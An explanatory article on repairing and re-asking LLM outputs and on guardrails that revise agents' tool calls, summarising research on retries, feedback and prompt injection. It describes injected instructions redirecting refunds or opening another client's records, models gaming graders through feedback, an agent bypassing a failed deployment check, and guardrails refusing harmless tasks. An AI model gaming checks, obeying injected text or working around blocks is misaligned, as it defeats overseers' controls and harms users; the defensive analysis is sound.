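Most repair tools aim for valid outputs, but far fewer outputs may be correct than valid. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a system that translates written requirements into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. If a formula is malformed, contradictory or trivially true, the system first tries simple edits, such as adding a parenthesis or correcting a keyword. A small trained network handles harder cases.

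Of every 1,000 outputs, 105 needed repair, and about 92 of those became valid. Only about 17 of the 92 (18.4%) had the same meaning as the reference formula, compared with 29.1% of outputs that needed no repair. Quansah and Bonnah suggest that the outputs needing repair came from harder cases, so the repairs may have done little damage. Needing repair was still a warning sign, and a team could use it to choose which outputs to review.

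*RepairFormer* (2026), which studies the repair of structured files, measures validity and data loss separately. It calculates data loss by counting the single-character edits needed to turn the repaired file into the original valid one, then dividing by the original's length. On one benchmark, an earlier repair tool made 97% of the broken files valid and scored 92% for recovery. Multiplying the two gives a combined score of 89%. Measuring data loss this way is useful for large files, but it treats all characters alike, so changing a refund from $120 to $720 would count as a single edit.

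Evidence on complete agents is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Prompts*, Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used an automated search at Airbnb to improve agents' prompts and add rules that apply when the agents call tools. One type of rule silently rewrites malformed arguments. On a test of multi-step tool calls, the search raised the success rate by an average of 14.2 percentage points, from a baseline of 51.0%. The changes also included new prompts and rules that block calls, so we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from repair.

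### When a repair can be silent

A program can reasonably repair an output without telling the user or asking the model if only one correction is plausible, the repaired output passes a second check, and the system keeps a record of the original.

The first condition excludes many repairs that look simple. In one of Verma's examples, an identifier had to start with a letter, but the model wrote "888_7th_avenue" for an entity whose name was a street address. Adding "building_" to the front would satisfy the rule, as would many other prefixes. If two programs chose different ones, the same building would have two identifiers.

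*Beyond Successful Play* (2026), which tests language models in a game between a hider and a seeker, applied a stricter policy. When one model's answer was malformed, the program recovered the action only if the answer contained a single complete field for it. In five of the test conditions, the program made 24 such repairs in 5,000 decisions. Reporting the count lets readers judge how much the repairs could have affected the results.

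A record of the original output matters most when something goes wrong later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 commands that coding agents issued on Windows. They found that software between the agent and the program it called often altered the command by accident. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran with no reported error 80.7% of the time.

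Analyses based only on the agents' logs attributed 95.1% of the failures to the model, although the intervening software had caused more than half of them. An unrecorded repair could mislead an investigator in the same way. Yang and colleagues' tool delivers each command in a form that the software can't alter, or refuses to run it.

For the refund agent, removing a code fence or converting the text "129.99" to a number would normally meet the first condition. Clamping the amount would not, so the shop should withhold the payment until it knows the right figure.

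The shop should also count how often each repair runs, because a frequent repair may point to a badly chosen rule. In Verma's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded a length limit 18 times, usually by a small margin. A program could have cut off the ends of those texts, but Verma instead checked them against higher limits, and all 18 passed untrimmed.

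## Asking the model again with feedback

A repair program can't work out how much the shop owes a customer, but a re-ask might produce the right amount, because the model can reread the customer's message and the order. A re-ask requires another model call and adds some waiting time, and the new output can also be wrong.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose the refund agent writes a record with an amount of $700 for a $70 order. The check compares the two numbers and fails the record. The program then calls the model again with the original instructions, the failed record and an error message explaining that $700 exceeds the order total of $70. The model writes a new record, and the program checks it. If the record passes, the payment goes ahead. If it fails, the program repeats the process until it reaches the attempt limit, then switches to another response, such as escalating or halting.

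As after a repair, the program should rerun every check, since the model might correct the amount and leave out the order number.

Some tools include the first call in their attempt limit, but Guardrails AI counts only the re-asks, so a limit of three allows four calls in total. The loop in Verma's study of structured output works the same way as Guardrails AI and allows three re-asks by default.

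A re-ask also differs from a retry after a technical fault. If the model provider is overloaded or the connection drops, Guardrails AI repeats the call after increasingly long waits, up to 60 seconds. These retries include no feedback because no output has failed a check.

Repeating a call with the same prompt may achieve nothing. According to *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model gives the same reply to the same input when its temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, is zero. The paper recommends telling the model what was wrong, limiting the number of attempts and stopping early if the model repeats itself. A program that stores replies to save money can also return the same failed answer, because it may reuse the stored reply without calling the model.

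### DSPy Assertions

DSPy is a Python framework for building programs out of several language-model calls. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty et al., 2023) added two commands to it, Assert and Suggest. Each takes a condition and an error message. If the condition is false, DSPy repeats the call that produced the output, with the failed output and the message added to the prompt. If the condition is still false when the attempts run out, Assert raises an error and halts the program, while Suggest logs a warning and continues to the next step.

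In an example from DSPy's documentation, a model has to find an actress who appeared in the film *The Shore* and played Ophelia for the Royal Shakespeare Company. Its search query exceeds the 100-character limit, so DSPy re-asks with a prompt that contains the query and an instruction to keep it short. The model's new query covers the same two facts but abbreviates the company to "RSC". By default, DSPy allowed two such re-asks.

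Singhvi and colleagues tested re-asks on four tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 500 test questions. They mainly used Suggest, which lets an output go on to the next step even if it keeps failing.

| Task | Compliance with a rule, without and with re-asks | Result on the task, without and with re-asks |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions that need several searches | Search rules obeyed: 66.2%, 88.0% | Correct answers: 41.6%, 43.0% |
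| Writing long answers with citations | Citations faithful to the source: 78.8%, 90.8% | Contains the right answer: 60.2%, 60.4% |
| Writing quiz questions in JSON | Correct JSON: 37.6%, 98.8% | Valid quiz questions: 30.5%, 70.5% |
| Writing tweets | No hashtags: 19.8%, 67.6% | Overall quality: 30.5%, 30.6% |

Compliance rose on every task, but only the quizzes improved much overall. Most of them had been unusable because of broken JSON, and fixing the format made many more usable. The tweets lost their hashtags but also became less accurate. The share containing the right answer fell from 46.0% to 41.0%, and the share faithful to the source fell from 79.0% to 70.4%. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that conflicting suggestions led the model to undo one correction while making another.

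Adding worked examples to the prompt improved the quizzes more than re-asking alone did. DSPy can choose these examples automatically. With them, and with no re-asks when the program ran, the model produced correct JSON every time and the share of valid quiz questions rose to 81.7%. Combining re-asks with examples that had passed the checks raised the share to 87.2%. A team that keeps re-asking for the same reason should therefore try changing the original prompt.

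DSPy no longer supports either command. According to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, two modules, BestOfN and Refine, replaced them in version 2.6. The developer sets a passing score and a maximum number of attempts, and writes a function that scores each output. BestOfN tries again until an output passes. Refine also gets advice from a language model between attempts and adds it to the next prompt as a hint. Both modules raise the temperature to 1 and bypass stored replies so that each attempt can differ from the last.

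If no output reaches the passing score, the two modules return the one with the highest score, whereas Assert raises a final error.

### What to put in the message

Feedback helps most when it tells the model what would be acceptable. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested two models on 50 text-based games, with at most four model calls. It compared raw error messages with feedback that gave the location of the fault, the value found there and the permitted alternatives. The full feedback raised the success rate by 44 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 42 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the gain came from the list of alternatives, and feedback with only the location and the value did about as well as the raw messages. The full feedback worked about equally well in JSON and in ordinary prose.

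Showing a model its failed output can make its next attempt worse. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. For the two smaller models, starting afresh worked better than any method that showed them their failed program. Showing them the program with placebo feedback gave a pass rate 6 to 7 percentage points lower than starting afresh, and real test feedback was not significantly better than the placebo. For the largest model, no method was significantly better than starting afresh.

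*Failing to Explore* (2026) reports a similar problem in interactive tasks, where models often repeated an invalid query after seeing the error. Its program therefore retries silently up to 20 times in an episode before sending an error message.

These results are compatible, because a list of valid moves gives a model information it lacked, while a failed program may mainly lead it to write something similar. In the refund example, a message that quotes the order total gives the model more information than one that says "invalid amount". The shop could also test whether leaving the failed record out of the prompt helps. These experiments used small or older models, so a shop with a stronger model should run its own comparison.

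### RAIL Guard: three ways to retry

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compares blind retries with two kinds of feedback on larger models. RAIL Guard is a product of the researchers' company, Responsible AI Labs, and scores an output from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions: fairness, safety, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and user impact. The researchers collected 4,276 answers from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to prompts in six fields, including healthcare, law and programming. Of these, 426 (10.0%) scored below the threshold of 7 overall.

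Each of the 426 then went through three procedures, with up to three attempts in each. In blind retry, the original model answered the prompt again without feedback. In self-repair, the same model received the evaluation and revised its answer. In the third procedure, a separate safety-tuned model rewrote the answer using the evaluation. GPT-5.2 also graded the usefulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

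| Procedure | Reached the threshold | Reached it on the five "fixable" dimensions | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Self-repair with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The original answers had a usefulness score of 4.70, and rewriting by the second model lowered that by 22.3%. Self-repair and blind retry did not differ significantly in usefulness.

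Between 82% and 93% of answers fell short on transparency, accountability and inclusivity. Verma and colleagues class these three dimensions as structural rather than fixable because, for example, a model that answers without sources can't become transparent about them by rewording its answer. The structural dimensions account for much of the gap between the two columns of pass rates. On the five fixable dimensions, feedback beat blind retry by only 7 points.

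Self-repair left 169 answers below the threshold. Verma and colleagues attribute 112 of these failures to the structural dimensions. Another 21 of the failures (12.4%) were answers that got worse, making up 4.9% of all the answers that went through self-repair.

Blind retry may look more effective than it was. The team selected these answers for their low scores, and a noisy grader would probably raise some of those scores if it graded the same text again. Regrading the unchanged answers would have shown how many "recovered" without a retry, but the team didn't do this.

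The 96.9% is even harder to interpret. RAIL Guard selected the failing answers, generated the feedback and graded the new answers, and the company had instructed its rewriting model to satisfy the same eight dimensions. The result therefore shows that the rewriter could satisfy this grader. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader may be biased and that they still need a study with human judges. RAIL Guard's two grading methods also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.46. A different grader measured the loss of usefulness, which suggests that the rewriter dropped content to raise its scores. That grader was one of the models under test, so it isn't fully independent either.

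A separate experiment tested each of the four models on 400 tool-call scenarios. Without a guardrail, the unsafe-call rate was 10.6%. Checking each call before it ran lowered the rate to 7.7%, and also letting the agent revise its plan after a refusal lowered it to 7.1%. The combined reduction was statistically significant, but the extra benefit of revision was not. Task completion stayed at about 71%.

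The experiment is too small to show that revising a plan is safer than rewriting an answer, as Verma and colleagues suggest it is. None of the 31 plan revisions led to a different unsafe call, which they contrast with the 12.4% for text. But the comparable figure for text is 4.9%, and at that rate 31 revisions would produce no bad outcomes about a fifth of the time.

### What an imperfect check does to retries

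Re-asking gives a bad output more chances to get past the check. To see how much this matters, suppose first that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is good, *a* the false alarm rate and *b* the miss rate. Each attempt then has three possible results:

- a good output passes, with probability *p*(1 − *a*);
- a bad output passes, with probability (1 − *p*)*b*;
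- the output fails, with the remaining probability, *r*.

The system makes a second attempt with probability *r*, a third with probability *r*², and so on. With *N* attempts, the chance of delivering a good output is *p*(1 − *a*) × (1 + *r* + … + *r*^(*N* − 1)). The chance of delivering a bad one is (1 − *p*)*b* times the same sum. The sum cancels when we calculate the share of accepted outputs that are bad:

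bad share = (1 − *p*)*b* / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*]

The result doesn't depend on the number of attempts. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) both prove versions of this formula.

Suppose a model gets a difficult task right 60% of the time, and the check rejects 5% of good outputs (false alarms) and accepts 10% of bad ones (misses). A single attempt then delivers a good output for 57% of tasks, a bad one for 4% and nothing for 39%, so 4 out of every 61 accepted outputs, or 6.6%, are bad. Allowing up to three attempts delivers a good output for 88% of tasks, a bad one for 6.2% and nothing for 5.9%, with an average of about 1.5 calls per task. Retries deliver many more good outputs, but they also increase the number of bad ones by about half.

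The miss rate affects the bad share much more than the false alarm rate does. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, cites a language model that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives when grading a set of maths problems. If we use these as the miss and false alarm rates in the example, 21% of accepted outputs are bad. The review also describes a stricter grader that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. With that grader, the bad share falls to about 2%, but the average number of calls needed to get an accepted output rises from 1.6 to 2.7.

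Requiring outputs to pass a second check as well would cut the bad share from 6.6% to 0.7% if the two checks' mistakes were independent. But checks often make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were marked correct by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

Small error rates add up when a job has several steps. If 6.6% of accepted outputs are bad at each of ten steps, and one bad step spoils the job, about half of the jobs go wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps and found that about half of the chains were correct without checks. They then had a program check the result after every four steps, and the model redid all four if the result was wrong. With these checks, only 1 chain in 100 failed, and a chain took the equivalent of about 25 model calls instead of 16. The checking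 program could calculate the right answer, so it didn't miss errors.

### When the same tasks keep failing

Tasks differ in difficulty, and the ones that need a second attempt tend to be the hard ones. Suppose again that the model gets 60% of outputs right, but now it always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the other 40%. The first attempt gives the same results as before, but later attempts are much worse.

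| Attempts allowed | All tasks equally hard: good, bad | 60% easy, 40% impossible: good, bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57%, 4.0% | 57%, 4.0% |
| 2 | 79%, 5.6% | 60%, 7.6% |
| 3 | 88%, 6.2% | 60%, 10.8% |

In the mixed case, the check wrongly rejects correct outputs on some easy tasks, and the second attempt gets those tasks accepted. After that, almost every newly accepted output is a bad one that the check missed. Three attempts raise the share of accepted outputs that are bad to 15%.

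Most real tasks fall between these extremes. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was right in an average of 27% of its attempts at a set of maths problems. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would have included at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then used a more thorough set to check whether it was correct. The share of wrong programs among those that passed the basic tests rose with the number of attempts, though only gradually for some models. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best limit on attempts for different levels of harm from a wrong program. When a wrong program did four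 times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if the calls were free. When the harm was greater, the best policy could be to make no attempts.

The refund desk has the same problem. Its check flags 278 refunds a day, and 180 of them are violations. Suppose the shop re-asks the model about all 278, and the model keeps proposing a bad refund in those 180 cases because it misapplies the returns policy. If the check misses 10% of bad outputs at random each time, it lets through 18 more bad refunds after the first re-ask and another 16 after a second, raising the total from 20 a day to 54. Nearly all of the 98 good refunds would also get through, assuming that false alarms are random too. If the check is a fixed rule and the model repeats the same record, re-asking doesn't change the result.

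These calculations and the results in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* support a low attempt limit. In that paper, about half of the possible improvement came within the first two iterations, and almost none came after the seventh.

### How feedback changes the odds

Feedback makes later attempts depend on earlier ones, so the formula no longer applies with fixed values of *p* and *b*. In the best case, the model uses the feedback to correct the fault. Suppose again that all tasks are equally hard, and that feedback raises the chance of a good second attempt from 60% to 90%. Two attempts then deliver a good output for 90% of tasks and a bad one for 4.4%, compared with 79% and 5.6% without feedback.

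Feedback can also help the model satisfy the check without doing the task any better. Suppose the second attempt is still good only 60% of the time, but the model learns from the message how to avoid detection, so the check misses half of the bad second attempts. Two attempts still deliver a good output for 79% of tasks, but the share with a bad one rises to 11.8%. The overall pass rate also rises, from 85% without feedback to 91%, so a team that tracked only the pass rate would think the feedback was working.

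The model can write a false value that passes the check without intending to deceive. If the error message says that refunds can't exceed $500, the easiest correction to a $700 refund is to write $500. That gives the shop the same false record as clamping and takes another model call. Similarly, if the message quotes a $70 order total, the model may write $70 when the customer returned only half the order.

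*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied this effect in loops where one model revises its output to raise the score another model gives it. The scores can keep rising while quality, as judged by users, stays flat or falls. The effect was weaker with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, which suggests that better models may be less prone to it. Graders can also have weaknesses unrelated to the task. According to *Checking the Checkers*, adding a single symbol or a generic opening phrase made Llama-3-70B accept an average of 80.6% of wrong answers, against 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

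DSPy's source code shows that Refine gives the model that writes its advice the scoring function's code as well as the score, which is unusually detailed information about the check. This can produce precise advice, but it also shows the model what the function doesn't check. For example, one function in DSPy's documentation tests only whether the answer to a question about Belgium's capital is one word long, so "Antwerp" would pass as well as "Brussels".

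To detect this kind of fitting, a team needs a measure that the loop doesn't use. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* for keeping evidence of quality that is independent of the score being optimised. The shop could have staff label a sample of accepted refunds as right or wrong, grouped by the number of attempts they took. If refunds accepted on the third attempt are wrong much more often than those accepted on the first, the shop should lower the limit on attempts. It could also run a final check that the error messages never mention, such as a comparison with the warehouse's list of returned items.

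### When the attempts run out

Libraries differ in how they handle outputs that still fail on the last attempt. DSPy's *Built-in module variants* describes ProgramOfThought, a module that has a model write code, runs it and sends back any error message. If the code still fails after three rounds, the default limit, the module raises an error, as does DSPy's deprecated Assert. Verma's retry function can return an empty value instead of a record, along with details of the attempts.

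Guardrails AI returns its usual result, with the raw output and a flag showing that validation failed. According to Guardrails AI's *Validation Outcome*, the result also includes the re-ask that the library would have sent next.

| Tool | What the application gets after the last failure |
|---|---|
| DSPy Assert (deprecated) | An error, which halts the program |
| DSPy ProgramOfThought | An error |
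| Verma's retry function | No record, with details of the attempts |
| Guardrails AI re-ask | A result marked as failed, with the raw output |
| DSPy Suggest (deprecated) | The last output, with a warning in the log |
| DSPy BestOfN and Refine | The output with the highest score |

Returning the last output is risky because it has already failed the check. In the earlier example with equally hard tasks, 5.9% of tasks have no accepted output after three attempts, and about 92% of the last outputs for those tasks are bad. Returning them anyway would raise the share of tasks with a bad output from 6.2% to 11.6%, while raising the share with a good one by less than half a percentage point.

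Returning the best output makes sense when the score measures degrees of quality. If a summary should have 75 words, one with 80 is better than one with 200 and may be good enough. Returning the best output makes less sense when the check gives only 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, because all failed outputs score the same. Refine replaces its best output only when a later one scores higher, so after three fails it returns the first attempt, which the model wrote before it received any advice. Refine doesn't label that output as a failure, so the application has to run the check again to detect it.

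A slightly faulty summary or tweet may be better than none. For a refund, the shop should use a loop that returns an error or an empty result when every attempt fails, so that a faulty record can't reach the payment tool.

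## Correcting an agent's planned action before it runs

An agent whose tool call fails a check has more options than a model rewriting a record. It can look something up, ask the customer a question or choose a different tool. The system can therefore block the call, tell the agent why, and let the rest of the task continue.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a broken kettle, and the refund agent opens the courier's damage report. Someone has planted an instruction in the report to send the money to a different account. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. If the agent proposes that payment, allowing it would send the money to the attacker, but ending the run would deny the customer a valid refund. The shop needs to block the payment and still get the agent to refund the customer.

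Unintentional mistakes can also spoil part of a good plan. For example, an agent may propose the correct refund before checking whether the customer returned the goods. Blocking the refund stops the payment but doesn't make the agent check for the return, whereas a message can include that instruction.

### How TRIAD revises a plan

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, describe TRIAD, a framework that checks every step an agent plans. Its guardrail, Tri-Guard, is a language model with 9 billion parameters. Each step goes as follows:

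1. The agent writes a sentence or two about what it intends to do and proposes a tool call.
2. Tri-Guard reads the user's task, the history of the run, the list of tools and the proposal. It writes a short analysis of what the user wants, what the call would do and whether any instructions came from someone else. It ends with one of three decisions: proceed, update or refuse.
3. After "proceed", the tool runs and its result joins the history. "Refuse" is for requests that are harmful in themselves. The agent receives the analysis with an instruction to call no tools and explain why it can't help, and the run ends.
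4. "Update" is for a legitimate task with a bad step. The agent receives its rejected call, the analysis and an instruction to revise. Tri-Guard then checks the new proposal in the same way.

Tri-Guard makes at most three checks per step. If the third also returns "update", the run ends without the tool call.

Once a call passes, the history keeps that call and its result but drops the rejected calls and the feedback on them. The injected text stays, so the agent could follow it again at a later step.

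In one recorded run, a user asks for a review of the legal implications of a merger. The agent calls a document-review tool, and the result contains a planted instruction to open another client's records. When the agent proposes to open them, Tri-Guard returns "update", with a note that the instruction didn't come from the user and a suggestion to continue with the legal and compliance tools. The agent then proposes a compliance check, which passes, and completes the task.

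Sun and colleagues trained Tri-Guard on agents' runs from a set of 5,288 tasks. They labelled a run "update" if the agent had followed an injected instruction, "refuse" if the user's request was harmful, and "proceed" if nothing was wrong. GPT-5.4 wrote the analyses, and the team discarded any whose decision disagreed with the label.

### What TRIAD saves and what it lets through

The main test used Agent Security Bench (ASB), which pairs each of 51 harmless tasks with each of 40 attacker instructions, making 2,040 cases. The attacker's instruction appeared either in the user's request or in a tool's result. An attack counted as a success if the agent called the attacker's tool at any point, even if it later changed course. The agent had to finish the whole task for it to count as complete.

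The table gives averages over four agents, built on Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1. The middle column uses Tri-Guard's base model, before Sun and colleagues trained it.

| | No guardrail | TRIAD, untrained guardrail | TRIAD, Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 74.45% | 5.48% | 10.42% |
| Task success | 28.45% | 26.42% | 68.60% |

The untrained guardrail stopped more attacks, but mostly by refusing whole tasks. When a similar injection appeared in the merger task, the guardrail returned "refuse" and the agent abandoned the review.

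For every 100 attacked tasks, Tri-Guard saved 42 more tasks than the untrained guardrail but let through 5 more attacks. It is therefore the better choice only if a successful attack costs less than about 8.5 times as much as a lost task. If a successful attack would cost a shop $500 and a lost refund request would cost it $10 in staff time, the shop should prefer the untrained guardrail, which is stricter.

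Most real requests contain no attack, so Tri-Guard's effect on harmless tasks also matters. On ASB's 51 tasks without injections, agents with Tri-Guard completed nearly as many as unguarded agents. But on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark that mixes harmful and harmless requests, agents with Tri-Guard refused 12.5% to 19.3%, while unguarded agents refused at most 4%.

TRIAD also slows the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, the average step took 7.0 seconds instead of 1.9, so a refund that needs five steps would take about 25 seconds longer.

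The benefit depends on how susceptible the agent is to injections. When the injection was in a tool's result, TRIAD cut the rate of successful attacks on GPT-5.1 from 27.4% to 11.4%. It raised task completion only from 70.4% to 72.8%, because GPT-5.1 already completed most tasks without the guardrail.

### TRIAD against ToolSafe

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) also sends feedback to the agent instead of ending the run. Its guardrail, TS-Guard, rates each proposed call as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe and explains the rating. Sun and colleagues ran ToolSafe with three of their four agents, leaving out GPT-5.1 because ToolSafe couldn't read that model's tool-call format.

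| Agent and place of injection | Attack success: ToolSafe, TRIAD | Task success: ToolSafe, TRIAD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, user's request | 10.3%, 11.6% | 1.5%, 60.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, tool result | 10.2%, 6.1% | 16.0%, 61.6% |
| Kimi-2.5, user's request | 3.0%, 12.0% | 4.2%, 51.1% |
| Kimi-2.5, tool result | 2.9%, 7.7% | 10.1%, 75.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, user's request | 4.5%, 11.2% | 7.3%, 73.8% |
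| Gemini-2.5-Pro, tool result | 4.7%, 6.1% | 10.2%, 81.3% |

TRIAD blocked fewer attacks than ToolSafe in five of the six comparisons but saved far more tasks in all six. The trade-off was best for Gemini-2.5-Pro with injections in tool results, where TRIAD saved 71 more tasks per 100 and let through between one and two more attacks. It was worst for Kimi-2.5 with injections in the user's request, where TRIAD saved 47 more tasks and let through 9 more attacks.

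The size of the gap is uncertain, because ToolSafe did much better in its developers' tests. Mou and colleagues report task success of 49.0% for GPT-4o and 58.1% for Qwen2.5-14B on ASB with injections in tool results, slightly higher than for the same agents without a guard. Sun and colleagues used different agents, limited each run to five steps and gave no credit for partly completed tasks. Any of these choices could have lowered ToolSafe's score.

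With TS-Guard in TRIAD's own loop, the Qwen3-32B agent completed only about 1% of the attacked tasks and refused around nine in ten. Letting the agent revise its action therefore isn't enough if the guardrail's feedback leads it to give up.

Mou and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback better by using the same guardrail, TS-Guard, either to end the run or to send the agent feedback. On AgentDojo, another benchmark of injection attacks, a GPT-4o agent completed 20.8% of tasks when TS-Guard ended the run and 42.8% when it sent feedback. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time either way, compared with 56.2% without a guardrail. On ASB with injections in tool results, task completion was only slightly higher with feedback, at 49.0% compared with 46.6%.

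### Catching ordinary mistakes

GuardianAgentBench tests mostly ordinary errors. It has 580 scenarios in areas such as calendars, email, finance and customer service, and in about a third of them a tool returns something troublesome, such as an error, incomplete data or an injection. Naik and colleagues built three checks that run together before each tool step:

- whether the call's arguments are valid and suit the context;
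- whether the agent has skipped a tool that the task requires;
- whether the call is redundant or irrelevant.

If all three checks pass, the tool runs. If any fails, the agent gets one message listing all the problems and can revise up to twice. If the second revision also fails, the system permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history of the run and all the feedback.

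The check for skipped tool calls addresses the most common fault of the strongest models. Skipped calls caused roughly half of the failures by Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. In one example, an agent creates a calendar event without first looking for conflicts.

Without the checks, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 429 scenarios and failed in 151. With them, it succeeded in 30 of the scenarios it had failed and failed in 2 where it had succeeded, which raised its success rate from 74% to 79%. Across six models, the checks added 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. Using safety instructions in the prompt instead of the checks changed scores by −0.3 to +5.5 points, and the checks did better for every model.

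The benchmark's 0.5% false alarm rate comes from the two lost successes. It excludes false alarms from which the agent recovered, so the checks may have interrupted good calls more often than the rate suggests. Some of the 30 recoveries could also be luck, since an agent may succeed on a second run without help. But luck would also turn some successes into failures, and only 2 of 429 changed that way. A bigger concern is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write the scenarios, ran the checks and graded the results. Its grades matched people's in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

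*Reinforced Agent* (2026) supports reviewing tool calls before they run to catch mistakes, such as deleting an alarm instead of changing it. It reports gains of 5.5% in recognising when no tool fits a request and 7.1% on longer conversations.

Feedback achieved much less in *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), which tested an agent on 45 desktop tasks altered so that an easy shortcut would do damage. In one, a user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the quickest method also deletes the history of other sites. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With a guardrail that allowed two retries, the agent again completed 28 safely, while 15 ended unsafely and the system halted 2. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it.

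The main problem was detecting dangerous actions. The guardrail judged 79.9% of actions correctly in a broader test but did much worse on actions from these altered tasks, and an agent gets no feedback about a danger the guardrail misses. In Verma and colleagues' small tool-call test, letting agents revise a refused plan likewise had no significant extra benefit.

### Rejection messages in the OpenAI Agents SDK

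A developer using the OpenAI Agents SDK makes the same choice in the code of each tool check. "Reject content" gives the agent a message instead of running the tool, and "throw exception" halts the run.

In OpenAI's example, a check looks for "sk-", the start of a secret key, in the text an agent is about to pass to a tool. If the text contains "sk-", the check rejects the call with the message "Remove secrets before calling this tool." The agent can then delete the key and retry, and the check runs again on the new call.

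For the refund tool, a rejection could include a message that the amount exceeds the order total and an instruction to look up which items the customer returned. An exception would suit a payment to an account unrelated to the customer, if the shop would rather investigate than let a possibly compromised agent try again.

A false alarm does more harm when it raises an exception that halts the run. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code has a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. At that rate, if false alarms are independent, a run with 100 calls has a 33% chance of at least one, so halting at each would needlessly end a third of such runs. According to Anthropic, a false alarm in Claude Code instead leads to a single retry, and the agent usually finds another way.

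### What the agent needs to be told

Mou and colleagues tested how much the message matters by sending a Qwen2.5-14B agent either TS-Guard's full analysis or only its safety rating. When tool results contained injections, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time with the full analysis and 26.0% with the rating alone. The analysis also raised task success from 52.5% to 58.1%.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *LEANGUARD*. Their system checks each call against formal rules, and they tested it with five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks. When the agent learned only that its call had not run, it later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 34 of 620 denials (5.5%). When the message also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange, it did so in 48 of 526 (9.1%). Overall task success rose from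 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most denied actions never went ahead in either case, and many shouldn't have. For example, if the rules say a ticket can't be cancelled, no revision makes cancelling it acceptable.

Some denial messages could include a corrected call. Sankar and colleagues used a program to search for small changes that would make a denied call permissible. It found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong values, and 64 of those changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The program ran after the agents had finished, so they never saw its suggestions. In 22 cases the agent had later made the same correction itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The suggestions look useful, but the agents that found the right correction may simply have been doing better on the whole task.

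*Environment Steering* (2026) also tells the agent where the values must come from. After a rejection, the agent receives the broken rule, specific feedback and the names of the relevant data tables. It must then write a database query that produces the new values, and a program checks both the values and their sources. At the refund desk, this would prevent the agent from just typing in an amount below the limit, because the amount would have to come from the order.

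Developers disagree about whether the agent should see the guardrail's reasoning. *StepGuard* (2026) blocks an unsafe call and asks the agent to reconsider without showing it that reasoning. This gives a compromised agent less information about how to get past the check, but it may also give an honest agent too little help, as the test with TS-Guard's bare ratings suggests. A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent which requirement it failed and what would satisfy it, without describing how the check detects violations.

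### When the agent ignores the message, works around it or loops

Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to take in the feedback. Before building TRIAD, Sun and colleagues tested existing guardrails on injected tasks and found that they detected 58.6% of the risks on average. Even when a guardrail detected the risk, fewer than 37.3% of attacks were blocked. The system should therefore withhold the call until a new version passes, so that an agent that ignores the feedback wastes time but can't make the payment.

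A harder case is an agent that reaches the same result by another route. Anthropic describes an agent that retried a deployment command with a setting that skips a preliminary check after the command had failed that check. Claude Code's refusal message includes an instruction not to work around the block. Because the agent may not comply, the classifier also evaluates what an action would do. For example, if the agent writes commands to a file and then runs the file, the classifier evaluates the commands.

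The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to approve a call. It doesn't receive tool results either, which protects it from text injected into them. In Anthropic's tests, adding both to its input made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions. Tri-Guard reads both, so it can identify the injected instruction, but it is also exposed to the attacker's wording.

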